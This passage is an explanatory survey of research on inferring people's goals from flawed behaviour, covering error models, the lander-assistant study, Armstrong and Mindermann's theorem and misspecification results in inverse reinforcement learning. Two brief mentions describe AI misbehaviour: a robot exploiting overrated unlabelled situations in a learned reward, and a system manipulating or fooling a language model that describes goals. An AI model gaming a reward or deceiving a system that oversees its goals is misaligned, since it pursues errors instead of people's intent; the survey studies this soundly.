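In an invented example, the two landing sites are equally likely to be the pilot's target before she presses any buttons. Four pilots in five know which thruster is which, and a pilot presses the button she believes is correct 90% of the time. The table shows the calculation after three presses that push the lander left.

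| Where she wants to land | What she believes about the thrusters | Prior | Probability of the presses | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | The truth | 0.4 | 0.729 | 0.2916 |
| Left | The reverse | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Right | The truth | 0.4 | 0.001 | 0.0004 |
| Right | The reverse | 0.1 | 0.729 | 0.0729 |

An observer who assumed that all pilots know the controls would favour the left site by 729 to 1, but one who allows for the mix-up would favour it by only about 4 to 1. More presses of the same button won't change the second observer's odds. A pilot who wants the left site and a pilot who wants the other site but has mixed up the controls are equally likely to press it, so the odds depend on how common the mix-up is.

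Now suppose the observer had already watched this pilot when her instructions were to land on the right, and she had pressed the same button three times then too. The probability that she has the thrusters mixed up rises from 0.2 to 0.99. When she drifts left again, this time without instructions, the probability that she wants to land on the right is also about 0.99. (This assumes that she hasn't noticed her mistake in the meantime, which a real pilot probably would.)

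### Learning the physics that people believe in

Reddy and colleagues' method applies this reasoning to whole sets of physical laws. It uses the formula for action probabilities from maximum causal entropy IRL, but computes the values with the physics the player believes in:

Q(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ]

Here s′ is the situation the player expects after taking action a in situation s, which may differ from what actually happens. V(s′) is the value of that situation, and γ is the discount factor. Ordinary IRL keeps the physics fixed and searches for the reward function R that makes the observed actions most probable. Here the researchers set the task, so R is fixed and the method searches for the physics the player expects.

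Recordings of the lander's movement show only the real physics, so the evidence about what the player believes comes from her choices. For example, if she keeps braking too late, her actions are more probable if she believes the lander falls more slowly than it does.

With only one training task, the method can explain anything the player does as the result of a belief that every action leads straight to the target. Adding tasks with other targets rules out this explanation, because the same action can't lead to all of them. The researchers also tried assuming that each press was a mistaken choice among the real actions, which limits how strange the player's inferred beliefs about the physics can be.

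The first tests used simulated players. In one simulation, the player moved through a grid of 49 squares, any of which could be the target, with scrambled beliefs about what the four direction buttons did. The method recovered these beliefs more accurately with more training targets. The problem was much easier when the scrambling was the same across the grid than when it varied by location. In a second simulation, the player thought the keys set a moving point's velocity, when they actually set its acceleration. The player kept swinging back and forth around the target or flying out of bounds, and the method correctly inferred that the player believed there was no inertia.

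The researchers then used the grid to test whether knowing the player's beliefs helps infer an unknown goal. Standard maximum causal entropy IRL failed to learn the reward from the misguided player's runs. The same algorithm learned it accurately when they gave it the player's beliefs about the physics, which their method had learned from other tasks. Learning the reward and the beliefs together worked better than chance, but much worse than learning the beliefs first.

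This suggests a general strategy of modeling how people go wrong on tasks whose goals are known, then using that model to infer goals that nobody has stated.

### Twelve players and an assistant

For real players, Reddy and colleagues built an assistant that replaces each command. When a player presses a button, the assistant uses the physics the player believes in to predict what the player expects to happen next. It then picks the one of the game's six commands that comes closest to producing that result under the real physics. For example, if a burst from a side thruster would tip the craft further than the player expects, the assistant might leave the thrusters off for that step. This method requires only an estimate of what each command was meant to do in the next instant, so it works without information about where the player wants to land.

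Twelve people practised for 9 to 18 rounds, then played 45 rounds with the assistant and 45 without it. The researchers varied which came first so that practice would not favour either condition. The game had nine possible landing sites. The researchers estimated how players believed the game's physics worked by comparing versions with different settings, such as engine power, and found that the game's speed mattered most. The players' actions best fitted a version that was slower than the real game and had weaker forces, and the players seemed to underestimate gravity.

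Players landed successfully more often with the assistant and crashed less often (p < 0.0001 for both). Reddy and colleagues plot each player's success and crash rates without giving averages, but players also rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and these ratings give some idea of the size of the effect.

| Statement | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
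| I landed between the flags | 1.92 | 4.00 |
| I didn't crash | 1.17 | 3.00 |
| My actions were carried out | 4.83 | 5.50 |
| My intended actions were carried out | 2.75 | 5.25 |

The assistant made a large difference, but players evidently still crashed quite often. They also felt the game followed their intentions better when the assistant overrode their commands.

The study doesn't prove that the players had false beliefs about gravity. Someone who understands the physics perfectly but reacts too slowly will also seem to be playing a slower game. A reviewer for NIPS 2018, the conference that published the paper, similarly asked whether the errors in the grid simulation might come from having to choose actions in real time. With the assistant, the craft moved 30% more slowly on average and players went from 18 actions per minute to 84, so having more time to react was probably a large part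 of the benefit. The assistant can help in either case, because it needs only an accurate prediction of the errors, whatever their cause.

Other researchers have used mistaken beliefs in different ways. *Assisted Perception* (Reddy, Levine and Dragan) leaves the user's commands alone and changes what the user sees, which could help someone who overestimates the distance to obstacles. *Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) infers a goal from a plan that can't work. In its example, a user asks a household robot for tea and tells it to climb a ladder to fetch the good tea leaves, not realizing that the robot can't climb. If the robot knows what the user believes about it, it can simulate the plan as the user imagines it, and the user's goal must be some part of the final state. That goal might include the good leaves, and it might in principle include the ladder standing by the cupboard,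 so the robot still has to ask a few questions. But it learns far more from the impossible plan than from the request for tea.

### Learning biases without naming them

The lander method works only if false beliefs about physics are a good description of people's errors. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives an example where it is easy to pick the wrong description. A student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, loses sleep working on it, and misses the deadline. She probably underestimated the work. But an observer who thinks her error is giving in to short-term pleasures might conclude that she enjoys writing through the night.

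An observer with a correct model of a person's errors can learn more about her preferences from biased behavior than from rational behavior. *Human irrationality* describes a person choosing between two rewards near a dangerous hole. A rational person keeps away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so her behavior doesn't show which she prefers. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which reveals her preference to an observer who knows about the optimism.

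Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases from data instead of specifying them in advance. They trained a neural network to predict what a person does from a map and a reward function, then searched for the reward function that best explained the person's behaviour on other maps. They assumed that people plan the same way on sufficiently similar tasks. They also needed either some tasks with known rewards or the assumption that people are close to optimal, because an unrestricted error model can explain any behaviour with any goal.

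All the people were simulated agents moving around 14-by-14 grids, and some were short-sighted, impatient, overconfident or underconfident. The method with known rewards learned from 7,000 examples and inferred the rewards in 1,000 more. The researchers then planned with each inferred reward and measured what percentage of the maximum true reward the plan earned.

| Simulated person | Network assumes perfect planning | Network assumes Boltzmann-rationality | Network learns biases from known rewards | Exact planner, no bias learned |
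|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 98.1 |
| Overconfident | 87.5 | 70.7 | 82.1 | 97.5 |
| Overconfident, with random slips | 7.0 | 84.1 | 79.2 | 8.7 |
| Impatient, with random slips | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 47.7 |
| Average of all 12 types | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 71.9 |

Learning the biases gave the best average. The version without any known rewards averaged about 85%, but it earned almost nothing when the researchers didn't start it from a model of a perfect planner.

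Shah and colleagues were nevertheless fairly pessimistic. Their network was only an approximate planner, and they concluded that the loss from approximation outweighed the gain from learning the biases. The top two rows support this conclusion, because an exact planner did much better there even when it ignored the person's overconfidence. But the same planner failed badly with people who made random slips. An exact planner that allowed for slips would probably do better.

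The results for people without slips may also overstate how well an observer could infer goals from failed attempts. Shah and colleagues suspect that assuming perfect planning worked well because these people usually reached the best square in the end. The observer could see where they had stopped and needed little other information. The place where a failed attempt ends is much less informative.

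### Going straight from behaviour to rewards

Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, leave out the model of how people plan. They train a neural network on pairs of behaviour and known rewards, so that it learns to predict the reward of any situation directly from the behaviour. The training minimizes the average of

(predicted reward − true reward)²

The behaviour needn't be a serious attempt at the task. In one test, a simulated robot arm had to pick up an object and put it somewhere. The researchers gave the network only gestures in which the arm reached towards the destination without touching the object. They then trained a robot with the inferred reward and scored it on a scale where 0 meant ending no closer to the goal than it began and 1 meant reaching the goal exactly. This robot scored 0.82, compared with 0.90 for one trained with the true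 reward. Methods that copied the gestures scored zero or less.

The network could also correct consistent mistakes. When the arm always reached for the mirror image of the goal, the network could learn to flip the position back. It did much better with distortions it could reverse, even severe ones, than with heavy random noise. On Shah and colleagues' grids, it came close to the maximum for every type of simulated person.

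The researchers prove that, with enough data and a sufficiently flexible network, this approach comes as close to the best possible guess as the behaviour allows. The proof assumes that the behaviour in use comes from the same distribution as the behaviour in training. The method also needs a lot of labelled data. In a harder version of the pick-and-place test, where the arm only circled around a wrong position, the score fell from 0.78 with 1,280 training tasks and 10,000 labelled situations per task to 0.02 with 80 tasks and 100 labelled situations per task. When the robot reached situations that the labels had missed, the network sometimes gave those situations too much reward, and the robot learned to exploit the error. This could be a serious problem for superhuman tasks, where a capable system is likely to reach situations that nobody has labelled.

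A variant that learned from optimal actions instead of rewards did about as well. But someone has to know the optimal actions to label them, and Schwarzer and colleagues point out that this prevents the system from becoming superhuman at the task. To label rewards, people only have to recognize a good situation.

### Comparing people with each other

Even when no goals are known, researchers can compare several people who attempt the same task. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2025) assumes that everyone shares a true reward function r, but that person i acts on a distorted version of it, r + εᵢ, with their own reliability, βᵢ. The method estimates all of these at once and gives more weight to people whose choices are more consistent.

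In a grid world, the method improved on ordinary IRL by an average of 30.3%. In Lunar Lander, with simulated players who were both biased and erratic, the resulting policy earned 1.28 times the best player's reward, while a similar method without the individual estimates earned 0.68 times that reward. Beliaev and Pedarsani don't guarantee that their method recovers the true reward, and they mostly measured performance rather than the accuracy of the inferred reward.

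A mistake that everyone makes is the hardest for this method to detect. Suppose that safety should have a weight of 5, and three equally reliable people act as if it were 2, 3 and 4. Their true biases are −3, −2 and −1. But a shared weight of 3, with biases of −1, 0 and 1, predicts the same behaviour. Beliaev and Pedarsani penalize large biases to stop them from absorbing the whole reward, and here the penalty favours the wrong answer. The donut method had a similar weakness because it treated agreement between attempts as a sign that they were right.

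Shared mistakes are probably common. In the lander study, the researchers used earlier participants' games to estimate what each player believed about the physics, and the player's own games gave the same answer. The players evidently all misjudged the physics in much the same way, and the researchers could tell only because they knew where the players were supposed to land.

### From easier tasks to harder ones

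None of these studies tested whether an error model carries over to harder tasks than those it was learned from, which superhuman tasks would require. In the lander study, players had the same nine landing sites with and without the assistant. Another NIPS reviewer suggested adding a test with a different objective, such as hovering, which would have given some evidence about whether the physics players believed in carries over at least to a new task of similar difficulty.

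Shah and colleagues think it reasonable to believe that people plan the same way on variations of one task, but they doubt that errors carry over much further. They think people probably have different biases on different tasks, because they use rules of thumb specific to each. Reddy and colleagues' simulation also gives reason for doubt, since errors were much harder to learn when they varied even across a single small grid.

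Some mistaken beliefs give more reason for optimism. Reddy and colleagues cite a classic finding that people tend to ignore or underestimate inertia when they judge how objects move. Someone who makes this mistake with a ball may well make it with a spacecraft. The lander players also had so much in common that an error model might carry over to people who have never done the training tasks.

The cause of an error matters more when the task changes. Suppose the lander game ran at half speed. Players who had crashed because they reacted too late would do better, while players who underestimated gravity might still brake too late. These two causes are hard to tell apart in the original games, so an assistant could assume the wrong one and correct mistakes that players no longer make.

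A wrong correction can be worse than none. If the network that learned to flip mirror-image reaches were used on a person who reached straight for the goal, it would place the goal on the opposite side. The same kind of mistake could happen if people's errors change between the training tasks and the real one.

Easy tasks may also fail to reveal the errors that matter. A person who plans only three moves ahead looks like a perfect planner on any task that takes three moves. Researchers would therefore want training tasks that people fail at even though the goal is known. Superhuman tasks with checkable results, such as beating the best chess programs, meet this condition. People's losing games could provide plenty of data on the errors they make when a task is beyond them. But it is hard to say how similar those errors are to the ones people would make in a fifty-year plan for a country's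 water supply.

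## The losing chess player: why behaviour alone does not fix the goal

In 1997 the chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game against the computer Deep Blue, with $700,000 at stake in the match. It would be absurd to say that he was trying to lose and won by mistake. Stuart Russell, who helped to invent IRL, used this example to question the practical importance of a theorem about inferring goals from behaviour. Stuart Armstrong, who had helped to prove the theorem, replied in *Large language models can provide "normative assumptions" for learning human preferences* that he had tried to lose to his young daughter without making it obvious, and had sometimes won by mistake because she missed the trick he left for her. He is pretty sure that Kasparov wouldn't play his strongest chess against a young daughter for Monopoly money.

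A weak move against Deep Blue was probably a mistake, but the same move against a child may be deliberate. Observers can tell the difference because they know that players want to win prizes and that parents sometimes let their children win. The theorem concerns an observer who sees only the moves.

### A winning move played one time in five

In an invented example, a player reaches the same position many times and considers two moves, one that wins and one that loses. She plays the winning move 20% of the time. With two options, the Boltzmann formula simplifies to

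P(winning move) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × d))

where d is the reward for the winning move minus the reward for the losing one. A probability of 0.2 requires

β × d = ln(0.2 / 0.8) ≈ −1.386

Her moves determine the product of β and d, but not β and d separately. If β is 1.386, then d is −1, so she wants to lose and sometimes slips. If β is −1.386, then d is +1, so she wants to win but errs systematically, perhaps because the losing move looks better than it is. Both explanations predict exactly 20%, so another million games from this position would not favour either.

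Researchers normally assume that β is positive. That is reasonable for most behaviour, but here it forces the conclusion that she wants to lose.

The observer would reach a different conclusion if her mistakes were scattered. Suppose she had 30 legal moves and divided the other 80% equally among 29 losing ones. She would play each losing move about 2.8% of the time, so the winning move would be her most common choice. A Boltzmann model with β ≈ 1.98 and d = +1 would fit, and the observer would correctly infer that she wants to win.

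In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) prove a general version of this. They assume unlimited data and a person who takes every available action at least occasionally. The Boltzmann model then leads to a reward function with the right optimal policies exactly when the person's most likely actions are the best ones. The distribution of the remaining mistakes doesn't matter. A model that assumes perfect behaviour tolerates no departure from that assumption. The Boltzmann result helps with people who usually get things right, but many failed attempts at hard tasks come from people whose most likely action is a mistake.

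### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

The theorem comes from *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017), which appeared at NeurIPS in 2018. Armstrong and Mindermann split a person's behaviour into a reward function R and a planner p. The planner takes a reward function and returns a policy, so it includes all the person's skill, ignorance and bias. A pair (p, R) is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π. To favour the observer, they assume that it already knows π and can therefore predict what the person would do in any situation.

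"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" proves that every reward function is compatible with every policy, given a suitable planner. The proof takes one line, because the planner can ignore the reward and return that policy. So without assumptions about the planner, observing someone's behaviour rules out no goals.

They then describe three compatible pairs that anyone could construct from the policy alone. They call these pairs degenerate.

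| Planner | Reward | What it would mean for the chess player |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wanted to make exactly these moves |
| Indifferent | 0 for everything | She wants nothing and makes these moves anyway |
| Perfectly anti-rational | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She dislikes every move she makes and always picks the worst option |

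Most people would prefer a fourth explanation, in which she wants to win but doesn't notice the trap. This explanation pairs a planner p with a reward R, and its mirror image, (−p, −R), produces the same behaviour. The planner −p reverses the sign of its reward and then acts as p would, so given −R it does what p does given R. The chess explanations with β = 1.386 and β = −1.386 are mirror images in this sense.

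An assistant that acts on the wrong pair could do as much harm as possible. Suppose an assistant chooses the player's move for her, and the outcome is worth 1 to her if it is the one she wants and −1 if it isn't. If the assistant always plays the winning move and she wanted to lose, its regret (the reward it could have earned minus the reward it did earn) is 2. If it tosses a coin to choose between winning and losing, its expected regret is 1 whichever outcome she wants, and no strategy has a better worst case. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, in general, whatever the assistant does, its regret under some compatible reward is at least half the worst possible.

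### Why simple explanations do not help

Many hypotheses fit any set of data, and scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's more surprising result is that choosing the simplest doesn't work for inferring goals.

The measure of simplicity here is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. A program that specifies a compatible pair can output the policy with one more step, applying the planner to the reward, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. A program for a degenerate pair is the policy plus a few lines, such as an instruction giving a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does. Degenerate pairs are therefore among the simplest compatible pairs.

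The mirror image of a pair needs only two extra minus signs. The original might be a few bits shorter or longer than its mirror image, depending on the programming language. This difference stays the same however much behaviour the observer sees, so more data will not show which pair is correct.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not exclude the degenerate pairs. Limiting the complexity of the planner or the reward separately does not exclude them either, because one of the two is trivial in each degenerate pair. Machine learning researchers usually keep models simple with techniques called regularisation. An introductory note to Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* cautions that the proof doesn't clearly extend to these techniques, but suggests that they would not be enough either.

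A preference for simplicity would choose a degenerate pair over the sensible one only if the sensible pair is more complex. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that it is, arguing that a sensible pair has to specify which behaviours are biases and how strong each bias is. For example, irrelevant numbers influence how much people will pay for things, seemingly more for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, and sometimes change their minds when someone argues with them.

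This part is weaker, because a complicated explanation can still be the shortest one available. The laws of physics are complicated, but a record of every event would be far longer without them. If people's behaviour comes from goals and a flawed planner, describing the goals and planner might be the shortest way to describe the behaviour. Even then, the sensible pair would be only a few lines shorter than the degenerate ones. The argument about mirror images doesn't rely on the conjecture, and it alone leaves open whether the chess player wants to win or lose.

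### Doing better than the person

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano found a similar problem by thinking about how an AI system would use the goal. If the system only has to match an expert, it can learn to predict what the expert would do and then do that, without separating goals from mistakes. A perfect model of the chess player would choose the winning move 20% of the time.

To play better than she does, the system has to decide which of her moves were mistakes. It should always choose the winning move if she wants to win, and never choose it if she wants to lose. Both explanations predict her behaviour equally well, so more accurate predictions can't show which is right. This is why Christiano considers the error model "the main affair".

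Christiano describes what he calls the easy goal inference problem. The observer has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and has to find a reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He thinks even this problem is still wide open. He doubts a model of human imperfections would be any easier to write down than a complete model of human behaviour. He also suspects that better cognitive science might show that the question was not well defined.

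Christiano is more optimistic about narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, where people act more or less rationally and a simple error model is roughly right. He thinks the approach probably won't work for designing a city, running a company or setting good policies. The earlier cases mostly support his view of narrow domains. Fairly simple error models were useful both in the maze, which had three gems, and for the lander, which had nine landing sites. A fifty-year plan for a country's water supply is much more like designing a city.

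### Watching the player in other positions

Armstrong and Mindermann cite earlier research showing that if someone always acts optimally, an observer who sees them in a sufficiently varied set of environments can identify their reward, apart from its scale and a constant. They show that this may not work when the person's rationality is unknown, because a pair and its mirror image predict the same behaviour in every environment.

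In practice, though, more environments can help a lot. Suppose the player also faces some easy positions where she can give checkmate in one move, and she does so 95% of the time. Then β × d = ln(0.95 / 0.05) ≈ 2.944 in the easy positions. The table shows the β that each goal requires.

| Goal | Easy positions | Position with the trap |
|---|---|---|
| She wants to win (d = +1) | 2.944 | −1.386 |
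| She wants to lose (d = −1) | −2.944 | 1.386 |

In the first row, she sees simple wins and falls into a trap. In the second, she avoids winning in a difficult position but keeps giving checkmate by mistake in easy ones. The first is much more believable because people rarely make systematic mistakes about something so easy. But that judgment relies on knowledge about people, and the table would look just as consistent to an observer without it. Learning error models from tasks with known goals needs a similar assumption, that people make the same kinds of error on other tasks.

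Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about the reward or the planner that an observer can't deduce from behaviour alone. People often agree about what others want, even though the theorem applies to people too, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some of these assumptions. They hope that a few minimal ones, together with enough data, will be sufficient.

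Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the problem with a poker player, Alice, who holds a very strong hand. Only one hand beats it, but her opponent, Bob, has been betting as if he has it. Alice calls. She may want the money and trust the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and take his confidence as a sign that he will. An observer could find out which by watching her play when she already knows his cards. But Armstrong and Mindermann point out that anyone who interprets her behaviour this way is already relying on many normative assumptions.

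Looking inside Alice's head might help too. The paper gives two programs that make the same decision, one by estimating her chances from the cards and the other by estimating them from Bob's behaviour. The variable names make it obvious which program has the money as its goal, but a brain doesn't come with such labels.

Even a complete understanding of an agent's mechanism may not be enough to identify its goal. Armstrong describes a machine that presses one button until someone flips a switch, and then presses another. Its program fits three descriptions: the machine values the first button and the switch coerces it, it values the second and the switch frees it, or the switch changes what it values.

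### Where the assumptions could come from

Some normative assumptions seem too obvious to cause trouble. In a discussion of Armstrong's post, a reader said that he had used a knife that morning to make a sandwich, when he could have stabbed himself with it. This seems enough to reject the idea that he always does what he least wants, so he saw the theorem as a weak argument against IRL. Armstrong agreed that a few obvious constraints exclude many rewards, but thought that a huge number of bad ones would remain, and that adding enough constraints to exclude them all would amount to writing the right answer by hand. He said that he wanted to make IRL work, not to discard it.

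Neither of them showed how many constraints would be enough, so it is hard to say who was right. The sandwich example works well because nearly everyone knows what stabbing does. For a superhuman task, people may not know which actions are equivalent to stabbing oneself.

Another reader suggested looking for behaviour that makes no sense under any goal. Suppose someone trades an A and an E for a B, the B for a C, and the C for an A. She is back where she started, minus an E. If she later gives up an A for ten Es, she evidently values Es, so at least one of her trades was probably a mistake. This lets an observer find errors without knowing the goal, but it assumes that she doesn't enjoy trading for its own sake.

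Armstrong later suggested that language models could supply the missing assumptions, because people often write about what others want and why they fail to get it. He gave GPT-3 two short stories in which Kasparov made the same inferior queen move, and asked whether Kasparov really wanted to win. GPT-3 answered that he definitely did when he was playing Deep Blue for a $700,000 prize, but that he probably cared more about encouraging his young daughter when he was playing her.

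This test was fairly easy because the second story stated that Kasparov was trying to encourage his daughter to play chess, so GPT-3 only had to repeat the motive. Language models have improved greatly since then, and researchers have used GPT-5 to work out what people in videos of failed backflips were trying to do. The suggestion now looks practical for ordinary human goals, but it is less clear how well it would work for goals that people have rarely written about.

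One reader repeated Armstrong's questions and got the same answers from a version of GPT-3 trained with human feedback, but mostly unhelpful answers from the original version. The version trained with feedback may just have been better at answering questions. But it is also possible that some of a model's normative assumptions come from the company that trained it and the people that company hired to rate answers.

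Armstrong adds two caveats. A model may write sensibly about human flourishing without meaning the same thing by it as people do, and people have no definition of flourishing that covers every future situation. Some readers thought that sufficiently capable models would have no trouble with either. Armstrong replied that a separate system pursuing the goals a language model had described might manipulate or fool the language model.

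Another reader proposed asking a language model how a person with a given goal would behave, rather than what goal explains the behaviour. Researchers would then look for goals that predict what the person did. This is the likelihood in Bayes' rule, with the language model as the error model. The reader argued that texts describe people's behaviour fairly well but seldom describe their goals accurately. Several goals might still fit, so the reader suggested collecting more varied behaviour to choose among them.

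### When the error model is slightly wrong

Any assumption about how people err will be at least slightly inaccurate. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study how much inaccuracy an observer can tolerate. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies in the same order, to 1, where they are as different as possible.

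Some inaccuracies do no harm. With the Boltzmann model, using the wrong positive value of β still gives a reward that ranks every policy correctly. This is compatible with the earlier finding that overestimating β causes serious errors, because Skalse and Abate assume unlimited data and place no limit on the size of the rewards. Under those assumptions, a wrong β only makes the inferred rewards too large or too small.

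Other results are much less encouraging. Under the Boltzmann model, and any other error model in which behaviour varies continuously with the reward, almost opposite rewards can provably produce almost identical behaviour. In the two-move formula with β = 1, for example, a player who values winning 0.01 more than losing plays the winning move 50.25% of the time, and one who values losing 0.01 more than winning plays it 49.75% of the time. An observer would need about 160,000 moves to distinguish either player from a coin toss with reasonable confidence. A very small flaw in the error model could also reverse the inferred preference.

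Misreading such a weak preference might not matter much. But people's behaviour can also be almost random because they don't know which actions help. This is likely to be common in superhuman tasks, so people could care a great deal about the outcome and still reveal very little about what they want.

Skalse and Abate also prove that no guarantee holds if the algorithm is even slightly wrong about how heavily a person discounts the future. In an invented example, a reward function gives a reward of 990 for stepping onto a certain square and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it on the next step. With an assumed discount factor of 0.99, the later penalty counts as 990 and cancels the reward, so no behaviour could rule out this pair of values. If the true discount factor is 0.98, the penalty counts as only 980, and each visit to the square is worth 10. A system that planned with this reward function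 would then make detours to the square, even if the person's actual goal was worth only 1.

A sensible algorithm would favour smaller rewards and probably wouldn't choose those payments. The theorem is about what researchers can guarantee, and the typical error may be much smaller. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting which rewards are considered could avoid some of these problems, as long as the true reward is still included. In their earlier paper, they note that a wrong discount factor can be harmless if only a single step earns a reward. A goal such as checkmate comes close to this.

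Mistakes about how the world responds to actions cause the same kind of trouble. If the observer is even slightly wrong about the dynamics the person was planning with, there is no longer any guarantee about the reward it infers. It would make this mistake with the lander pilots if it assumed that they knew the physics. If the dynamics later change, none of the standard models can guarantee that the inferred reward will still lead to the right behaviour, even with a perfect error model. Many rewards fit the original behaviour equally well but can recommend different actions under the new dynamics.

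### Mistakes that reveal more than good play

Chan, Critch and Dragan, in *Human irrationality*, found that inference with a bad error model can be worse than no inference. They simulated people with various systematic biases and had an observer treat the biases as Boltzmann noise. The observer's conclusions were sometimes worse than its prior. In one example, a person walks to a small reward nearby because she doesn't look far enough ahead to notice a larger one. The observer infers that she values the small reward almost as much as the large one.

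With the right error model, though, irrational people can be more informative than rational ones, like the optimist who risked falling into the hole. Chan and colleagues also simulated a driver merging into traffic, with four equally likely settings for how much the driver cares about speed and other things. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between two cars whatever the setting. A driver who plans only three or five steps ahead does the same if speed matters little, but tries to overtake and leaves the road if it matters a lot. The table shows how much an observer with the correct model learned from each driver. Identifying the setting with certainty would score 1.386, and narrowing the four settings to two would score 0.693.

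| Steps the driver plans ahead | Information gained |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.696 |
| 5 | 0.562 |
| 7 | 0.004 |

The competent driver reveals almost nothing, while leaving the road is a failure that shows how much the driver wanted to go fast.

Random mistakes can also show how strongly someone prefers one outcome to another. A perfectly rational player always takes the better of two moves, whether it is slightly or vastly better. A Boltzmann-rational player with β = 1 makes the worse move 27% of the time if the difference in reward is 1, but only 12% of the time if it is 2. Chan and colleagues prove that in some problems of this kind, an observer can identify the reward completely from noisy choices but learn nothing about it from perfect ones.

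They also found that the error model doesn't have to be exact. An observer that knew the type of bias often did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann noise, even if it was wrong about how strong the bias was. Modelling short-sightedness as heavy discounting, when the person stopped planning after a fixed number of steps, also worked better than ignoring it. These are average results for small simulated problems, so they are compatible with those of Skalse and Abate, who study the worst case. They suggest that finding the main bias is more useful than measuring it precisely, although each simulated person had only one bias and real people have many.

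### Keeping every goal that fits

An observer can also decline to choose and report every reward that fits, as the feasible-set method of Kim and colleagues does. The method keeps a reward function r if

max(r · d′) − r · d ≤ ε

for every demonstrator. Here d lists how often the demonstrator takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less, and r · d is the average reward that this behaviour earns. The maximum is over all possible behaviours d′, and ε is the declared upper limit on the demonstrator's shortfall. To make the shortfalls comparable, the rewards are never negative and always add up to 1.

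The chess player shows what the limit does. She plays the winning move with frequency 0.2 and the losing move with frequency 0.8.

| Reward for winning move | Reward for losing move | Best possible | What she earns | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

If the researchers set ε at 0.3, they rule out that the losing player simply wants to win. To keep that possibility, they have to raise ε to 0.8, and then they can't rule anything out. Now suppose they add a second player with the same goal, who plays the winning move 90% of the time, and set ε at 0.2 for her. Her shortfall would be 0.1 if she wanted to win and 0.9 if she wanted to lose, so they can rule out any strong preference for losing. But the researchers could set such a strict limit only because they already knew that she was good at getting what she wanted,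 so the limit is itself a normative assumption.

Provided that the limits are correct, Kim and colleagues prove, a new demonstrator is certain to shrink the set if

ε < α / n

where α is the share of her time that she spends on actions the others never took in those situations, and n is the number of situation–action pairs they covered. If the others covered 100 pairs and she spends half her time elsewhere, her limit must be below 0.005. This looks strict, but the rewards for all pairs add up to only 1, so a typical reward is tiny. The condition is sufficient rather than necessary, and a looser limit may also shrink the set.

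They give two guarantees about how closely the set matches the rewards that make the best policy optimal. The first keeps the mismatch small if some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally and their limits are small. The second requires, for every seriously wrong reward, a demonstrator with an accurate limit who would fall further short of the truly best policy if that reward were the real one. No demonstrator has to be nearly optimal. The player who falls into the trap would look better if her goal were to lose, so she can't help exclude that goal. More generally, if every demonstrator behaves in the same mistaken way, the set will always contain a reward that makes the mistake optimal.

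Kim and colleagues also prove that two common kinds of IRL, maximum entropy methods and methods that learn from rankings of demonstrators, can remain wrong by a fixed amount even when the first guarantee makes the feasible set's error arbitrarily small.

Their experiments illustrate the second guarantee. In a grid with 20 shortcut portals, each demonstrator knew about only one portal and otherwise took the best ordinary route. The researchers measured how far the truly best policy fell short under the inferred reward, so a lower score is better. As the number of demonstrators rose from one to 20, the score fell from 0.389 to 0.043 with their method, but only from 0.564 to 0.550 with maximum entropy IRL. They also trained a small language model on examples from five demonstrators who could each use one arithmetic tool correctly. With all five, the model preferred a fully correct answer to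 a nearly correct one 75% of the time. The maximum entropy method averaged 32%, which is worse than guessing.

These results are encouraging for tasks that no single person can complete, because the researchers combined demonstrations from people who each knew a different part. But someone knew how to use each portal and each tool. If nobody can do a certain part, the demonstrations may contain nothing that corrects the mistake everyone makes.

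Kim and colleagues list the need for known limits as a weakness. They suggest starting with mild values when the limits are unknown, then tightening them while monitoring performance on validation data. That requires a way to score the results, which people may not have for a superhuman task.

To choose among the remaining rewards, the researchers pick the one under which the demonstrators most outperform a policy known to be much worse, such as acting at random. This works only if the demonstrators are better than that policy. The player who falls into the trap does worse than she would by moving at random, so the rule would select losing as her goal.

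An assistant can look for an action that is good under every reward in the set instead of choosing one reward. Opening the door on the way to both gems is such an action. If a chess player may want either to win or to lose, no move serves both goals, and the assistant would have to ask her.

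## Game players that outperform the poor play they learned from

An observer who can't tell whether a chess player wants to win could show her two of her games and ask which went better. Her answer would help show what she counts as playing better. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* introduced T-REX, an algorithm that learns from comparisons like this. T-REX takes a set of poor runs, ranked from worst to best, and fits a reward function that explains the ranking. A program then learns to maximize that reward, and it often does better than any of the runs.

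### Fitting a reward to a ranking

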